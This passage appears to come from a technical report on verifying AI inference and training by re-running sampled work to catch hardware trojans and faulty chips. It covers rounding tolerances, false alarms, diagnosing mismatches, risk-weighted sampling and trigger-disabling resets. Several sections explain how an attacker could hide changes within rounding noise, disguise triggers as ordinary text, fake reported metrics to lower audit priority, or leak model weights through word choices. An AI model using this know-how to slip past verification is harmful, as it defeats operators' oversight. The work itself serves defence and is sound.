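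To measure the danger, the researchers simulated an attacker who could adjust the values at every block boundary at once, and used an optimization program to look for the smallest adjustments that would change the model's prediction. In some tests any wrong prediction counted, and in others the attacker had to produce a chosen one. In many configurations with bfloat16, the successful adjustments were within or close to the range of ordinary rounding differences, so a tolerance strict enough to catch them would also reject many honest results.

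With float32, a 32-bit format, the rounding differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller. They stayed well below the smallest successful change in every configuration, so Jin and colleagues recommend float32 as the minimum precision for checking inference. But float32 numbers take up twice as much memory, and accelerators multiply them more slowly.

Training did not have the same gap, even with bfloat16. A simulated attacker changed the model's weights to plant a backdoor or make the model mislabel a chosen sample. The changes had to be orders of magnitude larger than the rounding differences, even though the attacker needed to succeed on only one sample. This test covered deliberate changes to the stored weights, so it doesn't rule out a smaller error in one training step that later steps amplify.

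Jin and colleagues consider the inference attack difficult in practice, because a dishonest provider would have to solve the optimization problem while the customer waits for an answer. But a trojan's designer who knows which model the chip will run and which prompt will contain the trigger can calculate the changes in advance. Storing those changes on the chip and applying them to many numbers at several points in the network would be harder, and no published trojan is known to have done this. If a trojan could do it, even re-running every request in bfloat16 would probably not expose it.

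## Mismatches caused by rounding and faulty chips in working data centers

Two non-defective chips can give slightly different results for the same request, and a defective chip can give a badly wrong one. Most of the mismatches that spot checks find in a working data center will therefore not come from a trojan. The checker has to set a tolerance wide enough to allow ordinary differences, then find out what caused the mismatches that exceed it.

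### Why honest runs differ

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. Just above 256, bfloat16 can represent only every second whole number, and 257 rounds down to 256. As a result, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, but 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Accelerators usually add in a more precise format, which reduces these differences but doesn't remove them.

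An accelerator splits long sums into parts, and how it splits them depends on how many requests it is processing together. A language-model server groups requests that arrive at about the same time, so the arithmetic behind one customer's answer depends partly on how busy the service is. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) lists other sources of variation, including differences between GPU models, software versions and the programs that carry out each operation. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of many sub-networks, a token's route can also depend on the other requests in the group, because each sub-network has limited capacity.

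These differences can change the answer. If two tokens are almost equally likely, a tiny numerical change can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the text follows from that choice. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers to the same prompt over 1,000 runs, even though it always picked the most likely token.

A checker can avoid most rounding mismatches by using the same GPU model and software as the original run, with programs that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. It can then require identical results, as *ReplayAudit* does, and any payload that changes a recorded number will fail the check. However, a chip of the same model may carry the same trojan, and using a chip of a different design requires a wider tolerance.

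Srivastava, Arora and Boneh reduced this conflict in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024). In their method, the trainer computes in a more precise format than it needs, rounds the intermediate results, and tells the auditor which way it rounded the borderline ones. Three Nvidia GPU models then produced identical training runs for networks of up to 117 million parameters. Because they share a manufacturer, these GPUs would not provide independent checks for a trojan planted by someone at Nvidia.

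### What a tolerance hides

Language models usually pick each token partly at random, which makes two honest runs differ even more. Karvonen and colleagues remove this source of variation by giving both sides the same random seed. The model gives every possible token $i$ a score $\ell_i$, and a common sampling method adds a random number $g_i$, multiplied by a setting $T$ called the temperature, and picks the highest total. The checker knows the seed and therefore the random numbers, so it can compute how far the recorded token $t$ falls short of its own first choice:

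$$\text{margin} = \max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_t + T g_t).$$

The margin is zero if both sides choose the same token. The checker feeds the prompt and the recorded answer through the model in one pass, so one differing token doesn't affect the comparison of later ones. This pass also processes three to five times as many tokens per second as generating the answer did.

Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters, using 2,000 prompts and up to 512 tokens per answer. They compared honest runs on various hardware with runs they had altered. The table gives results for the largest model, Qwen3-30B, which they checked on a single Nvidia H200 GPU. The last column excludes the few tokens that the checker's own sampling settings would have ruled out.

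| Original run | Tokens that match | Margin exceeded by one token in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, one H200 | Almost 100% | 0.91 |
| Honest, four H200s | 98% | 2.47 |
| Honest, one A100 (an older GPU) | 97% | 6.53 |
| Honest, one H200 with different software | 95% | 7.48 |
| Altered, less precise key-value cache | 96% | 3.62 |
| Altered, weights rounded to 4 bits | 93% | 4.88 |
| Altered, wrong random seed | 85% | 9.05 |

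The honest run with different software matched the checker on fewer tokens than the altered run with the less precise cache. A tolerance wide enough to pass every honest setup would therefore also pass some altered ones.

The wrong-seed run gives an idea of how much a tolerance reduces the checker's sensitivity. With the wrong seed, about 15% of tokens change to another plausible word, much as they would if a payload swapped words. If the checker is allowed one false mismatch per 10,000 honest tokens, the tolerance can be 0.91 when the original run used an H200, and the checker catches about two-thirds of the changed tokens. When the original run used an A100, the tolerance has to be 6.53, and the checker catches fewer than one in 100.

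At 1% sampling, a trojan that fires 299 times has a 95% chance of being detected if the comparison is perfect. If each firing swaps a single word in this way, the chance falls to about 86% with matching GPUs and below 3% with the A100. A payload that forced a very unlikely word would still exceed either tolerance, but one that changed "safe" to "unsafe" where the model was undecided might not.

Karvonen and colleagues designed their method to catch persistent changes, so they average the margins over many tokens. For Qwen3-30B, 300 tokens are enough to distinguish 4-bit weights from the original almost perfectly. Detecting the less precise cache typically takes 1,000 to 5,000 tokens on the two smaller models.

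Averaging the margins over a batch is a poor way to detect a trojan that fires only once. If the payload changes one token in 10,000 and that token's margin is 10, the average rises by 0.001, which is less than the chance variation of about 0.0025 between honest batches from the A100. Counting only the largest margins helps detect rarer errors. This method reliably detected a simulated bug that affected 1% of tokens, but that is about 100 tokens in a batch of 10,000, rather than one.

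A second method is more sensitive because it compares values inside the network. The provider stores a short fingerprint of these values for selected tokens, and the checker computes the same fingerprint in its re-run. Two tokens are then enough to detect 4-bit weights. Different hardware makes the check harder. To detect the less precise cache almost perfectly on Qwen3-30B, the provider has to store 0.375 bytes per token if both sides use an H200, but 30 bytes per token if the original run used an A100. Even this comparison can miss a deliberate error small enough to pass as rounding, as Jin and colleagues found with bfloat16.

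Shared seeds also limit what a trojan could leak through its choice of words. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) consider an attacker who controls an inference server and hides a model's weights in ordinary answers. Fixing the seed leaves the attacker few acceptable words to choose from. Their detector runs on a separate server with its own hardware and software, and reduces the information that can leave Qwen3-30B in this way to less than 0.5%. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one.

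### Chips that silently give wrong results

A chip with a manufacturing defect can produce wrong results without any error signal, which engineers call silent data corruption. In *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) estimate from Google's data centers that about 1,000 chips per million do this. Across 11 computing platforms the figure ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million, and newer generations were not clearly better. These are minimum figures, because Google's tests don't find every bad chip.

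At that rate, a data center with 10,000 accelerators has about ten that silently corrupt data. To measure how often such chips produce wrong outputs, Google added checks to thousands of training jobs, covering 1% of their running time. The median defective accelerator gave 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours of checked time, or one every 45 days. If all ten bad chips matched the median, checking 1% of their work would catch one error about every 15 months.

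Some chips are far worse than the median. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* examined 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests, each holding several accelerators. The researchers paired each one with a sound machine and trained the same model on both, using software that fixed the order of every operation. Sound machines always agreed to the last bit, so any difference came from a fault. On the worst machine, an average of 2.9% of the values from one part of the network were wrong, so spot checks would find such a machine almost immediately.

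Silent corruption occurs regularly in large training runs. The same paper cites Meta's report that it interrupted Llama 3 training six times in 54 days, a count that covers only the errors somebody noticed. It also cites Google's estimate of one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

Google finds few of its defective machines by checking the results of real work. On one widely used server platform, tests before the machines entered service found 12% of the defective ones, and later tests found 29%. Monitoring for crashes and other suspicious events found 49%. Checks built into important software found the remaining 10%, though they could only find machines that every earlier method had missed. A trojan that alters one result without crashing anything would probably be detectable only by this last method.

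Some defects appear only with particular data, as a trojan with an input trigger would. Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues (2021), in *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale*, traced missing files in a Facebook database to one core of one processor. The software used powers of 1.1 to calculate file sizes. The core correctly gave 142 as the whole-number part of 1.1⁵², but gave 0 instead of 156 for 1.1⁵³, so the software treated the affected files as empty and didn't save them. The machine's logs recorded no error. Facebook found hundreds of faulty processors by running a large set of tests on hundreds of thousands of machines over more than 18 months.

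Other defects depend on which instructions the software uses. In *Cores that don't count*, Hochschild, Turner and colleagues (2021) call unreliable processor cores "mercurial" and warn that a small change in code can greatly change their reliability. According to passages of that paper quoted in *Unreliability At Scale* (2021), Google saw a few such cores per several thousand machines. It found one group of them after a harmless software update made heavier use of some rarely used instructions.

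Another core made encryption errors that cancelled out when it decrypted data it had encrypted itself. Any other core that decrypted the same data got gibberish, so a check that ran only on the suspect core would have found nothing wrong.

A defect can also stay hidden for a long time. In the study of 15 machines, one matched its healthy partner exactly for the first 450 training steps and then began to diverge. Three of the machines showed no errors in one set of tests, although they had failed the cloud company's tests.

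The researchers also tried checksums, extra sums that test a matrix multiplication without repeating it, but these didn't detect the errors reliably. They concluded that recomputation may be the best method in practice and suggested a form of sampled re-execution. Large training runs usually divide each step's data among many groups of chips. A spare group could repeat a different group's work at each step and compare the gradients. With 100 groups, this would check 1% of the work.

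### Ten false alarms a day

In a data center with a billion requests a day, 1% sampling means 10 million checks. If one check in a million reports a mismatch for an innocent reason, the operator gets

$$10{,}000{,}000 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} = 10$$

false alarms a day. A trojan that fires once a day adds 0.01 true alarms a day, or one every 100 days. By then the operator will have investigated about 1,000 false ones. Even if the operator knew that the trojan was there, the probability that any given alarm came from it would be

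$$\frac{0.01}{10 + 0.01} \approx 0.1\%.$$

More sampling doesn't improve these odds, because it increases true and false alarms by the same factor. For true alarms to be as common as false ones, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to one per billion checks.

False alarms also lower the earlier detection probabilities, which counted any mismatch from a trojan as a detection. If a trojan fires 299 times a day, 1% sampling finds about three mismatches from it each day. But the daily number of false alarms, which averages ten, typically varies by about three in either direction. The operator would need about five days of counts to distinguish the increase from this variation. To find the trojan sooner, someone has to investigate individual alarms.

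One false mismatch per million is also optimistic for a check that needs a tolerance. At one false mismatch per 10,000 tokens, about 5% of honest 500-token answers would contain at least one, causing roughly 490,000 alarms a day. Rinberg and colleagues give their detector's false-positive rate as below 1% in the abstract and as 0.01% in the introduction. If these rates applied to each check, the first would mean fewer than 100,000 false alarms a day and the second about 1,000. Exact replay on matching hardware can avoid most of these alarms because rounding no longer causes mismatches.

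### Finding the cause of a mismatch

The operator can narrow down the cause by repeating the computation on the suspect chip, on other chips of the same model, and on a second trusted chip from a different supplier. The table shows whether each repeat would reproduce the disputed result, assuming the operator restores the same software, settings and group of requests.

| Cause | Suspect chip | Other chips of its model | Second trusted chip |
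|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding | Yes | Yes | Close to it |
| Fault in the first trusted chip | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| One-off fault, such as a cosmic ray | No | No | No |
| Defect in the suspect chip | Often | No | No |
| Design mistake | Yes | Yes | No |
| Input-triggered trojan in every chip of the model | Yes | Yes | No |
| Input-triggered trojan in one chip | Yes | No | No |
| Trojan whose counter has moved past the trigger | No | No | No |

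A different software setup can produce the same pattern as a trojan in every chip. When Karvonen and colleagues checked five companies that offered the same Llama model, the outputs from two of them diverged from the reference, partly because those companies used an older prompt format. The operator should therefore compare the settings first, which is much easier than testing chips.

To distinguish rounding from a small deliberate error, the operator can repeat the computation on trusted hardware in a more precise format, such as float32, to get a reference close to the true value. If the disputed result is much further from the reference than an ordinary bfloat16 run, rounding is an unlikely explanation. If it is equally close, the test can't show whether the discrepancy came from rounding or a deliberate error. Altenbernd and colleagues note that the effects of real faults can also resemble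 harmless numerical noise.

A defective chip may not repeat its error when a computation is rerun, because errors can depend on voltage, temperature and how hard the chip is working. In the study of 15 machines, one machine made errors very rarely when the researchers compared results after every part of the network, but at every training step when they compared results only once per step. The researchers think the frequent comparisons slowed the accelerators down and so made errors less likely. An operator who repeats only one block on an otherwise idle chip could miss a defect for the same reason, so the repeat should run the full workload, many times. By the rule of three, 300 clean repeats show with 95% confidence that the error occurs in no more than about 1% of such runs.

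Repeat runs without a mismatch don't rule out a trojan triggered by a counter, so the operator should keep a record of the original mismatch and see whether similar ones appear on other chips.

An input-triggered trojan is easier to study once a spot check has caught it, because the record contains the trigger. The operator can replay the affected block, changing a few inputs at a time to see which ones matter. Facebook's engineers did something similar with their faulty core, cutting 430,000 lines of machine-level code down to 60 that still produced the error.

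The result could help distinguish a trojan from a defect. Facebook's core also gave zero for 1.1⁶⁸ but calculated 1.1⁷⁸ correctly, so the defect affected several unrelated inputs. An error that appears only when eight neighbouring numbers match one exact pattern would be much harder to explain as an accident. But a design mistake could affect almost as few inputs, and comparing outputs can't show whether somebody caused the error on purpose. That would require inspecting the circuit or its design files.

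Few mismatches get this much attention. Mitra and colleagues report that proving a chip defective in service can take experts several months. Google sends fewer than 10% of the defective chips it detects back to their manufacturers for detailed analysis, and in 36% of those cases the manufacturer can't reproduce the fault. One reason is that manufacturers often can't run a customer's full workload and mostly repeat their own tests. A trojan's designer would have made sure the chip passed those tests. Operators usually replace the chip without further analysis. This works well for a defect, but if every chip of that model carries the trojan, the replacement will too.

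## Input-aware and adaptive sampling

Uniform sampling is as likely to re-run a request for a recipe as a request to approve a large payment. A checker with some idea of where a trojan might act can re-run those requests more often and others less often, keeping the total number of re-runs the same, and can change the rates after a mismatch. This improves detection if the checker guesses better than chance and reduces it if the checker guesses worse.

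### A separate rate for each item

Give each item $i$ its own sampling rate $r_i$, where an item is whatever the checker re-runs, such as a request, a block or a training step. If there are $N$ items and the budget allows $rN$ re-runs on average, the rates must satisfy

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i = rN.$$

When the checker decides separately for each item, the chance of catching a trojan that fires on a set of items $F$ is

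$$P = 1 - \prod_{i \in F} (1 - r_i d).$$

With equal rates this is the earlier formula, $1-(1-rd)^k$.

Suppose a program ranks a day's billion requests by how suspicious they look, and the checker can re-run 10 million of them, or 1%. It re-runs 8 million chosen at random from the 50 million most suspicious requests and 2 million from the remaining 950 million. With a perfect comparison, the checker catches a trojan firing in the top group with probability 8/50, or 16%, and a firing outside it with probability 2/950, or 0.21%.

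If a share $h$ of firings falls in the top group, the average chance of catching a firing is

$$0.16\,h + 0.0021\,(1-h),$$

which exceeds the 1% of uniform sampling only if $h$ is above 5%. The threshold equals the size of the group, however much of the budget the checker moves into it. A random ranking would also put 5% of firings in the top 5% of requests, so the ranking has to beat chance.

The table gives the chance of at least one detection when the trojan fires ten times. Uniform sampling would give 9.6% in every row.

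| Firings in the top group | Chance of detection |
|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 2.1% |
| 1 of 10 | 17.6% |
| 5 of 10 | 58.6% |
| 10 of 10 | 82.5% |

If the ranking is wrong and all 299 of a trojan's firings fall outside the top group, the chance of detection is 47%, compared with 95% under uniform sampling. After a clean day, the checker could rule out more than about 17 firings in the top group, but the record would still be compatible with about 1,400 elsewhere, compared with about 300 under uniform sampling.

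### Ranking training steps by loss and update size

In *ReplayAudit*, Xia and colleagues measured what a ranking gains on real fine-tuning runs. Their auditor scores each training step on two numbers that the provider reports: the change in loss since the previous step, $c_i$, and the size of the weight update, $u_i$. To put both on one scale, the auditor measures how far each value $v_i$ lies from the run's median $m(v)$ and divides by the typical spread $b(v)$:

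$$z_i(v) = \frac{|v_i - m(v)|}{b(v)}, \qquad b(v) = 1.4826 \times \text{median}_j\,|v_j - m(v)|.$$

The factor 1.4826 makes $b$ match the standard deviation when the values follow a normal distribution. A step's score is $z_i(c) + z_i(u)$. The auditor draws about 80% of its checks from the 15% of steps with the highest scores, and the rest at random from all the steps it has not yet chosen. The score affects only which steps the auditor checks, and a step fails only if its re-run disagrees with the record.

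Xia and colleagues tampered with five steps in each of six 200-step training runs of a seven-billion-parameter model. In three runs they multiplied the learning rate by four at those steps, and in the other three they skipped the weight update. The top-ranked group contained 9 of the 15 steps with a raised learning rate but only 1 of the 15 with a skipped update. A random ranking would have put about two of each there.

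| Sampling method and tampering | Chance that ten checks draw a tampered step | Checks needed for a 90% chance |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, either kind | 23% | 74 |
| Ranked, raised learning rate | 64% in each run | 19 in each run |
| Ranked, skipped updates | 5%, 30% and 5% | 92, 33 and 92 |

The scoring formula probably explains much of the difference. Quadrupling the learning rate makes an update about four times as large, which puts it about three medians above the median. A skipped update has size zero, only one median below the median, so it scores about a third as much. The learning rate also shrinks toward zero by the end of these runs, so late honest updates are almost as small as skipped ones.

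Using a 100-step run on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, Xia and colleagues tested whether fewer checks save time. They calculated how many checks each method needed for a 90% chance of drawing a tampered step, then timed audits of that size.

| Tampering | Tampered steps in the top group | Checks, uniform and ranked | Median time, uniform and ranked | Change in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raised learning rate at five steps | 2 of 5 | 37 and 12 | 265.1 s and 134.8 s | −49% |
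| Raised learning rate at ten steps | 5 of 10 | 20 and 6 | 189.3 s and 62.5 s | −67% |
| Five skipped updates | 0 of 5 | 37 and 46 | 265.1 s and 364.8 s | +38% |

In the first row, the ranking cut the number of checks by 68% but the time by only 49%. A few scattered checks can still require a lot of replay from checkpoints.

These savings depend on information that a real auditor wouldn't have. Xia and colleagues set the number of checks using the known positions of the tampered steps, which they acknowledge are unknown in practice. They also timed every audit on the same honest run. An auditor who expected raised learning rates and chose 12 ranked checks would have had only an 11% chance of drawing one of the five skipped updates, compared with 48% for 12 uniform checks.

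If a trojan corrupts one step in 200, ten random checks have a 5% chance of including that step. The ranking raises this chance to 27% if the step is in the top group and lowers it to 1% if it isn't. A payload that reverses the sign of one product would probably not change the loss or the update size enough to put the step in the top group.

Xia and colleagues also showed that false reports can make the ranking less effective. When they replaced the reported numbers at the tampered steps with smooth ones, none of those steps reached the top group, and the auditor needed 92 checks instead of 74. Re-running a step does expose a false report. In one random audit, the provider had reported an update of size zero where the re-run gave 0.085, and the auditor rejected the run. But a false report can lower a step's rank, which makes the auditor less likely to choose that step for a re-run.

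### What a ranking needs

An input-aware scheme needs:

- a score that is related to the trigger and that the suspect chip does not compute
- access to every input
- a minimum sampling rate for every item
- choices that stay hidden until the operator has committed to the results.

If the suspect chip computes the score, a payload can alter the score along with the result, with the same effect as the smoothed reports. Computing the score elsewhere costs money that could pay for more re-runs. If scoring a request takes 1% as much computation as re-running it, scoring every request takes as much computation as re-running 1% of them, so the fair comparison is with uniform sampling at 2%. In the example above, the top group would then have to contain more than 11% of firings, instead of 5%, to beat uniform sampling.

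An operator can read its own customers' prompts, but a rival state's inspector is unlikely to get access to every input. Even the operator usually records the network's intermediate values only at block boundaries. A trigger in the middle of a block responds to values that nobody stored, and computing them for the score would mean doing most of the re-execution that scoring was meant to avoid.

Giving every layer a minimum chance of being checked protects against a wrong ranking. *TensorCommitments* ranks a network's layers by an estimate of how strongly each affects the answer, and checks the highest-ranked ones that fit the budget. If the verifier did this every time, a cheater who knew the ranking could alter any other layer without risk of detection. So the verifier follows the ranking with probability $\gamma$ and otherwise chooses at random from all layers. If the random choice includes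 a given layer with probability $c$, the verifier checks that layer with probability at least $(1-\gamma)c$.

For example, suppose the verifier can check five of 20 blocks, and it follows the ranking half the time and samples uniformly otherwise. It checks each of the top five blocks with probability 62.5% and each of the others with probability 12.5%. This minimum rate is half the 25% that uniform sampling alone would give every block, but without it the verifier would never check the low-ranked blocks.

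Hiding which requests are chosen takes more care here than in uniform sampling because the score can reveal the choice, so the operator should compute it only after recording the answer. Whether to publish the scoring rule is less clear. In Xia and colleagues' scheme, both sides know the rule and only the random draw is secret. But an accomplice who knows a rule for scoring prompts can reword the trigger request until it falls outside the top-scoring group.

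### Unusual inputs

An obvious way to score inputs is by how unusual they look, since ordinary work doesn't produce a good trigger. A small language model on separate hardware could estimate how predictable each prompt is and give the least predictable ones a higher sampling rate. This might well catch a crude trigger such as a string of random characters. The fractal that activates Zhao and colleagues' memory trojan would probably also stand out among ordinary photographs.

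A trigger that matches a secret pattern doesn't have to look unusual. A business letter of a few hundred words might have 60 places where either of two words sounds equally natural. That gives $2^{60}$ versions, or about $10^{18}$, and a data center with a billion requests a day would need about three million years to receive them all. The designer can pick one version as the trigger. Customers will almost certainly never send it by chance, yet it reads like any other business letter and gets an ordinary score.

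The same problem arises with the numbers inside the chip. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) gives one of $2^n$ input combinations as an example of a rare trigger. With $n$ = 128, nearly every combination the chip encounters could be new. A score that flags new combinations would then flag almost everything and would not distinguish the trigger from the rest.

Honest traffic also contains many unusual requests. Program code, chemical formulas, uncommon languages and damaged files could easily fill the top 5% of scores, leaving little room for the trigger even if it scores somewhat above average.

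### Rare activity inside the chip

A checker could look for rare events in the circuit instead of looking at inputs. Chip testers already do this when they look for trojans before a chip enters service. In *Design for Trust Utilizing Rareness Reduction*, Jayasena and Mishra define the rareness of a signal (the value on one wire) as the probability that it is 0 or the probability that it is 1, whichever is smaller. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, which happens 25% of the time with random inputs. Passing the result through a second AND gate with another random input reduces the probability of a 1 to 12.5%. Signals deep in a circuit can be much rarer.

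According to *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026), most stealthy trojans use rare internal values, rare input patterns or long sequences of events as triggers, which simulation and random tests may never produce.

Jayasena and Mishra describe two programs that generate test inputs to reach these rare values. MERO simulates the circuit with random inputs and lists every signal whose rare value appears less often than a set threshold. It then flips input bits until each listed signal has taken its rare value many times, for example 1,000. At least one test is then likely to activate a trigger that combines a few of these values. TARMAC searches for the combinations directly. It uses a logic solver to determine which pairs of signals can take their rare values together, groups signals that are all compatible with each other, and uses the solver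 again to find an input that gives every signal in a group its rare value.

The work grows quickly with the number of rare signals, since 1,000 of them form about 500,000 pairs. Jayasena and Mishra say existing methods become infeasible if a design has too many rare signals, or many with very low probabilities. The largest circuit they tested had about 300,000 logic gates, while a data-center accelerator has tens of billions of transistors.

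Both programs also need the circuit design, which an operator who buys its chips usually doesn't have. Hasan, Paria and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this requirement for general-purpose processors in *COVERT*. They took a public design with a similar instruction set and simulated ordinary programs on it to find the rare signals. A language model then described each signal as an event, such as a misaligned memory access, and wrote a test program to cause it. If the program failed, they returned the error to the model and had it try again.

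Hasan and colleagues ran the finished programs on two other processors, treating the processors' designs as unknown. The programs triggered 83% of the rarest events on one and 85% on the other. For triggers that require a sequence of events, coverage on the first processor ranged from about 60% to nearly 100%, depending on the part of the chip.

These results are encouraging for buyers who want to test a chip, but *COVERT* counts fairly frequent events as "rare". Its rarest group contains signals that take their less common value, or change at all, in up to 5% of clock cycles, which can be 50 million times a second on a chip with a billion cycles per second. Hasan and colleagues also counted how many events their programs triggered, not how many wrong results anyone noticed. An operator would still have to compare the chip's output with a trusted re-run.

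Ranking live requests by rare activity would be much harder than generating tests, because the checker would have to simulate the circuit on every request. Simulating a large chip is far slower than running it. If the simulator is a million times slower, a request that takes the chip one second takes the simulator more than 11 days. Re-running the request on trusted hardware would be much faster and would test the result directly. Rare-activity methods are therefore more useful for generating test inputs, which the operator can run on both the suspect chip and trusted hardware alongside normal spot checks.

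These methods also miss a trigger that depends on a secret pattern. The comparator from the earlier example reads 128 wires that carry data. If each wire is 0 about half the time, its rareness is about 0.5, so a program that lists signals below 0.2, the threshold in Jayasena and Mishra's tests, would leave out all 128. The trigger is rare only because all the wires must match at once, which has a probability of $2^{-128}$. The checker can't try every combination of wires and values, and nothing in the original circuit distinguishes this one from the others.

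The comparator's output changes so rarely that a simulation of the altered circuit would show a wire that never changes. But if the factory added the comparator after the design was finished, the checker's copy of the design doesn't contain it. The trojans in *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* sit inside standard cells, the ready-made building blocks of a circuit, where the usual methods of assessing trojans model them poorly.

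### Potential harm

A checker that can't guess the trigger may still know which wrong answers would matter most. Game theorists model the choice of what to check as an inspection game, in which an inspector with a limited budget decides how often to check each place, and a violator who knows those rates decides where to break the rules.

Let $H_i$ be what the attacker gains from a corrupted result on item $i$ that passes unnoticed, and suppose that an attacker who is caught gains and loses nothing. The expected gain from attacking item $i$ is $(1-r_i)H_i$, and the attacker chooses the item where this is largest. If one item offers more than the others, the checker can reduce the attacker's best option by moving some checks to it. The best rates therefore make every item worth attacking equally attractive:

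$$(1-r_i)H_i = V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r_i = 1 - \frac{V}{H_i}.$$

Items worth less than $V$ get no checks, and the size of the budget determines $V$.

If every item has the same $H$, the formula gives uniform sampling. Any other plan would leave some items below the average rate, and the attacker would choose one of those.

The improvement can be very large when the stakes are unequal. Suppose that 0.1% of a billion daily requests, such as security reviews of widely used software, are each worth 100 times as much to an attacker as an ordinary request. Under the formula, a checker with a budget of 10 million re-runs would re-run 99% of the valuable requests and 0.9% of the others. The attacker's best expected gain would fall from 99 times the value of an ordinary request under uniform sampling to slightly less than one. The valuable requests would use only about a tenth of the budget, so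 the others would lose little protection. By the deterrence condition derived earlier, a penalty of just over 1% of the gain would then make an attack on a valuable request unprofitable.

If 5% of requests are that valuable, harm-weighting helps much less. The whole budget covers only a fifth of them, which reduces the attacker's best expected gain from 99 to 80. The formula also leaves the other 95% of requests unchecked, so if the labels might be wrong, the checker should still sample those requests at some minimum rate.

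Potential harm is the most promising of these scores, because it doesn't depend on how the trojan works. Even if a designer makes the trigger look ordinary, the attack is only worthwhile on requests where a wrong answer would do harm. The main difficulty is that the operator often doesn't know what a customer will do with an answer. An accomplice could submit a program that runs in thousands of hospitals and call it a student exercise. The operator could limit this by ranking customers or applications instead of individual prompts, for example by re-running everything from a bank's payment system.

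Layers and training steps are harder to rank by harm than requests. *TensorCommitments* estimates a layer's influence from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from its weights, because layers with a few unusually large eigenvalues tend to change the output most when disturbed. It tests the ranking on 1,000 attacks per model, each of which adds noise to a random half of the layers and changes the next word. For the same budget, the ranking covered up to 75% more of the attacked layers than the alternatives. But random noise is a poor model of a trojan, because a designer who knows the network could calculate a harmful change for a low-ranked layer.

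Every training step contributes to the final model, and an error in any step might last. An operator could re-execute later steps at a somewhat higher rate, since less training remains to correct their errors. Without a better reason to favor some steps over others, a uniform rate makes sense.

### What to do after a mismatch

Once a check finds a mismatch that rounding can't explain, the operator can suspect a specific chip and re-run far more of its work. The operator should first take the chip out of service but leave it switched on, because a restart could reset a counter in the trigger.

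The next step is to re-run the chip's stored history. In the earlier example of a data center with 10,000 chips, one chip handles 3 million requests in 30 days. 100 trusted accelerators of the same speed can re-run those requests in about seven hours. If the trojan is in that chip alone and the comparison is sensitive enough, the re-run finds every corrupted answer still on record, so the operator can warn the people who received one.

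A response this thorough is practical only if alarms are rare. With ten false alarms a day, as in the earlier example, re-running 30 days of history for each would take 30 million re-runs a day, three times the normal budget. Re-running only the last day for each would take one million. The operator could start with the last day and go further back only if another mismatch appears or the diagnosis rules out an ordinary fault.

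If every chip of that model may carry the trojan, isolating one changes little, and the operator has to search the records of all the chips for similar inputs. If the diagnosis has shown that a certain phrase triggers the error, searching 30 days of prompts for it takes much less computation than re-running 30 billion requests. The operator can also send new requests containing the phrase to different hardware. If the trigger depends on numbers inside the network, a text search may miss it. In that case, the operator can reasonably start by re-running every request from the customer account that sent the first trigger, since an accomplice may have used it more than once.

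All of this limits the harm after a check first finds a mismatch, but it does not change the chance of that first detection, which depends only on the sampling rates used until then.

How much harm the response prevents depends on how often the trojan would have fired. Suppose the operator stops the trojan as soon as a check catches one firing. The $j$th firing then takes place only if the previous $j-1$ escaped, so a trojan that would have fired $K$ times fires on average

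$$\sum_{j=1}^{K}(1-r)^{j-1} = \frac{1-(1-r)^K}{r}$$

times, including the firing that exposes it. At 1% sampling this gives:

| Firings without a response | Mean firings with a response | Mean number prevented |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 63 | 37 |
| 299 | 95 | 204 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

A strong response is therefore valuable against a trojan that fires often but nearly useless against one that fires only a few times. Delays in reporting or investigating a mismatch reduce the benefit further.

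Auditing old records again raises the chance of a first detection, but this amounts to a higher sampling rate. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026), a scheme that proves randomly chosen parts of a language model's computation correct, calculates that if each audit has a 3 in 161 chance of finding the same error, 37 independent audits have a 50% chance of finding it and 160 have a 95% chance. If one of 161 parts is corrupt and each audit checks three, those 160 audits make 480 checks, whereas checking every part once takes 161 and is certain to reach the error.

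An outside complaint can be a far better guide to what to re-run than any score. If a company traces a break-in to a security hole that the AI model's review missed, the operator can re-run that review rather than leaving it to a 1% chance. The harm has already happened by then, and most wrong answers will turn out to be the model's own mistakes, which a sound chip reproduces. But if the operator still has the record, a mismatch would expose a trojan that had fired only once.

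## Scrambling inputs and resetting chips to disable triggers

The operator can scramble the numbers before they reach the chip, in a way that it can undo afterwards. Even if an accomplice sends exactly the right trigger, the comparator inside the chip never receives the pattern that sets off the payload. This works even when the trigger looks like an ordinary business letter, which no ranking of requests will pick out. The operator can scramble every request instead of a sample, so it can stop even a trojan that would have fired only once.

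### Resets, scrambling and reordering

A digital circuit can react to the passage of time, to a single input, or to a sequence of inputs. Adam Waksman and Simha Sethumadhavan proposed a countermeasure for each kind of trigger in 2011, and *Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources* (Waksman, 2014) describes them in detail.

Power resets disable timer triggers, because a counter loses its count when it loses power. Suppose that tests before sale run a circuit for 10 million cycles at a time and find no error. If the chip briefly cuts the circuit's power before every 10-millionth cycle, the circuit never runs longer without a reset than it did in the tests. A chip running at a billion cycles per second would need a hundred resets a second, while a 40-bit counter would need 18 minutes without a reset to fill.

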